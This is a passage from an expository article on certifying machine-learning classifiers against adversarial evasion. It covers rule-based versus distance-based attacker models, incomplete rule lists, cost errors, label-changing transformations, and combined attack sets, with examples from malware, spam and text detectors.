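A second reply is that the ball is a useful benchmark. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2018 critique, had helped to introduce the Lp test. According to the critique, he and his colleagues intended it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. If every input in a small ball has the same true label as the original, researchers can test a classifier on many new inputs without labeling them by hand. Goodfellow and his colleagues hoped that solutions would also work against other attacks, but by 2018 this did not seem to be happening.

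A distance-based certificate also covers small changes that nobody thought to list. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that attackers with full access to a model could evade it 90% of the time by changing 10 bytes. Attackers who prepared their files on a separately trained copy succeeded 35% of the time. Someone writing rules might easily overlook the bytes that matter, but a certificate against any edit of up to 10 bytes would cover them. RS-Del achieved a median certified radius of 137 byte edits, though for a different detector.

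### Incomplete lists of rules

A rule-based certificate does not cover an attacker who uses an unlisted rule. In the running example, the prediction for (8, 8) is safe because the attacker can lower the first feature only to 6. If another rule let the attacker lower it by 3 at cost 5, one use would give (5, 8), which the tree misclassifies.

A rule missing from the attacker model may also lead to changes in other features, because its result may satisfy the precondition of a listed rule. There is also no limit to how far a missing rule can move an input.

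For software, nobody can prove that a list of an attacker's possible changes is complete. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues exclude changes to source code from their list because a programmer can write a program with the same behaviour in a potentially unlimited number of ways. They also exclude removing entries from a behaviour report, which an attacker could do by rewriting the program. The near-zero attack success rates they report therefore apply only to attackers who use the listed additions and replacements.

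Gimenez and colleagues likewise say their guarantee holds only if someone updates the risk analysis as attackers gain new abilities. They note that criminals who buy malware as a service may lack the source code needed to lower the values of the chosen features, but the sellers presumably have it.

Defences have repeatedly failed against changes outside their list:

- The PDF malware detector that Chen and colleagues certified separately against insertions and deletions eventually failed on every file against a search that mixed the two.
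- Most of the PDF detectors that Tong and colleagues trained on a realistic search missed every file when the attacker switched to adding features.
- *Phantomware* (2026) discusses a malware detector trained only on adversarial examples, and concludes that greater variety among the attacks did not make it robust to broader, unknown kinds of future malware.

Only the first of these detectors had a certificate, and it remained valid, because the successful attacks went beyond what it covered.

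An attacker can also chain known changes together. *Q-MALDetect* (2026) reports that training on several kinds of attack reduced the success rate from 32.9% to 9.0% for an attack that inserts do-nothing instructions, but a compound attack that applies changes in sequence still succeeded 34.0% of the time, down from 78.7%. A rule-based certificate has an advantage over training on examples here because it covers every sequence of listed changes within the attacker's budget.

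This advantage also holds against attackers who use AI to search for the best sequence of changes. *REPLICANT* (2026) trains a policy on a substitute detector to choose which changes to make to a piece of malware and when to submit the result to the real detector. However well the policy is trained, a valid certificate rules out evasion by any combination of the listed rules within the budget.

An AI system that invented transformations would be more dangerous than one that only selected existing ones, because a defender might learn about a missing rule only after an attack had succeeded. REPLICANT is evidence only of automated selection, but a system that writes working code could plausibly do both.

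### Errors in the costs

Even with a complete list, the certificate depends on the assumed costs. In the running example, lowering the first feature by 1 costs 5, so a budget of 10 allows two uses and (8, 8) is safe. If the true cost is 4, the budget still allows only two uses and the certificate holds. If the true cost is 3, the budget allows three uses, so the attacker can reach (5, 8) and the certificate fails.

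Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, study people who change their features to obtain a favourable decision, such as a loan. Each person makes a change only if it secures the decision and costs less than the decision is worth to them. Suppose a lender adds up two features with weights 3 and 4, and the cost of a change is an L2 distance in which one unit of each feature costs c₁ and c₂. Someone who will spend up to u can raise their score by at most

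u · √((3/c₁)² + (4/c₂)²).

With u = c₁ = c₂ = 1, cheating can add at most 5 points to an applicant's score. If the second feature actually costs half as much to change, the maximum is about 8.5, so an applicant who is 6 points short of approval can get it by cheating only in the second case.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that any error in the relative costs can be disastrous in the worst case. For any two different sets of costs, there is a population that can be classified perfectly under either set, but every classifier that is perfect under one set is wrong about half the people under the other. They construct this population to exploit the error, so the result does not predict what happens with typical data.

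Their problem is also harder than certification because honest people change their features too. A lender who expects everyone to inflate their score by 5 points might raise the threshold by 5. If applicants can manage only 3, the lender will reject some who deserve a loan. To be accurate, the lender therefore needs an estimate of how much applicants can inflate their scores that is neither too high nor too low.

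A certificate holds as long as the assumed costs are no higher than the true ones, so an evaluator can deliberately set them low, though fewer predictions can then be certified. With a cost of 3 in the running example, (8, 8) would no longer qualify, even if the true cost were 5. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld propose a similar precaution for training, minimising the worst error over a set of plausible costs. They advise keeping this set as small as possible while still being confident that it contains the true costs.

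### Rules that change the true label

The loss under attack compares every altered input with the original label, which is correct only if the transformation leaves the true label unchanged. This condition can fail for the census rule that adds an hour to a person's working week when the classifier predicts whether income exceeds $50,000 a year, because the extra hour could raise the person's income above that threshold.

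Someone who works 40 hours every week at $24 an hour earns $49,920 a year. If they falsely report 41 hours, the correct label is still "low". If they really work the extra hour, they earn $51,168 and the correct label is "high". The two forms can be identical, so no classifier that reads only the form can be right about both. A certificate that the prediction stays "low" when the form says 41 hours would therefore guarantee a mistake about the person who really works them.

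Calzavara and colleagues do not specify whether their rules change only what a person reports or also the underlying facts. The same ambiguity affects their house-price data, where one rule adds 50 square feet of living space. Building an extension may change what the house is worth, but misstating its area does not. An evaluator could avoid the problem by stating that each rule changes only what a person reports, and by omitting fields that the lender or buyer verifies.

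Word substitutions can change the correct label in a similar way. The language model that Jia and colleagues use to screen replacements checks fluency more than meaning. "Inexpensive" can fairly replace "cheap" in a hotel review, but replacing it in "a cheap thriller" removes the insult. If the rest of a short review is neutral, a classifier that must give both versions the same label may have to get one of them wrong.

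### Checking and extending the rules

Mistakes in a rule-based attacker model are easier to discuss than mistakes in a distance-based one. A bank's fraud officer can judge whether customers could overstate their working hours without anyone noticing, and an editor can strike "inexpensive" from a list of allowed synonyms. But nobody at the bank could say whether customers will stay within an L2 distance of 0.05 in normalised features.

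Rules can also come from observed attacks. Gilmer and colleagues praise earlier work by Sculley and colleagues, who noticed that spammers were misspelling words typical of spam and designed a filter to resist this. The filter still made mistakes, but it addressed a tactic that spammers were using.

When attackers find a new transformation, the evaluator can add it to the attacker model and certify the classifier again. With TreeCert, this only requires editing a file of rules and running the tool again. Other transformations may need new mathematics. For example, certificates against synonym substitution do not cover changes in word order. *Text-CRS* (2023) extends certification to reordering, insertion and deletion by describing each as a combination of moving words and changing their embeddings. Each operation needs a suitable kind of random noise.

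A new analysis may also show that many predictions are no longer safe, and then the defender has to retrain the classifier. Until then, attackers can exploit those predictions. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish reactive defences, which respond to known attacks, from proactive ones, which must withstand attacks designed later. Extending the list after an attack is reactive, which may be good enough for a spam filter that its operator updates every day, but not for a system where one successful attack does serious harm.

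### Combining rules with a ball

An evaluator could use rules for the known actions and a small L∞ ball for everything else, but checking the two attack sets separately misses attackers who combine them. For example, the input (8, 8) passes both checks, because neither the rules nor any L∞ change of up to 0.5 can change its label. But an attacker can apply the second rule twice to reach (8, 10), then make an unlisted change of 0.1 that pushes the second feature past the tree's threshold of 10 and changes the label to +1.

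To cover attacks that mix rules with small unlisted changes, the attack set must allow those changes before, between and after the rules. Drawing a ball around each vector that the rules can reach is not enough, because an earlier small change might satisfy a rule's precondition. An attacker written as a program could have a second budget for the unlisted changes. TreeCert should be able to handle this, since it accepts attackers written as programs and the unlisted changes are simple additions. Calzavara and colleagues tested TreeCert only on attackers defined by rewriting rules, so its precision on mixed attacks is unknown.

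The combined set covers small unlisted changes and small errors in the size of each step. It does not cover large changes missing from the list, which is the main weakness of rules. It also does not correct a rule or radius that allows the true label to change, and it adds inputs whose labels the evaluator has to trust. Certifying a prediction over this set does not show that the prediction is correct.

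The combined set also makes certificates harder to obtain. In the running example, (8, 8) fails for any positive radius because the rules alone can bring its second feature exactly to the threshold. If real attackers cannot make the extra change, that failure is a false alarm. The point (8, 7) remains safe for any L∞ radius below 1 because the rules leave both features at least 1 from a threshold.

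In *Beyond Robustness*, the share of inputs on which one tree was provably safe fell from 93.3% to 39.9% when every feature could first move by up to 0.03. Almost all of the drop came from real failures, which would be false alarms only if attackers could not make these small initial changes.

The Twitter spam detector built by Chen and colleagues lost much less performance. Its five verified properties cover both low-cost features and small changes to all features. It caught 81.6% of spam accounts, compared with 87.0% for an ordinary detector, and its false alarm rate was only 0.1 percentage points higher.

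Each of the five properties covers one kind of change, so together they are weaker than a certificate for the combined set. Stability and small neighbourhood each limit how far the score can move, and when an attacker mixes these changes, the sum of the limits still bounds the movement. The high-confidence property does not extend to mixtures, because it ensures only that a confident detection survives a change to a low-cost feature. That change may lower the score to the threshold, and a small further change could then push it below.

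Whether robustness is worth the loss in ordinary performance depends on how common attackers are. In the best case for Chen and colleagues' detector, it would still catch 81.6% of the spam accounts that try to evade it, while the ordinary detector would catch none of them. Even then, it would catch more spam overall only if at least 6% of spam accounts tried to evade detection. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar calculation for an image classifier trained to resist L∞ changes, which outperforms an undefended one only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time.
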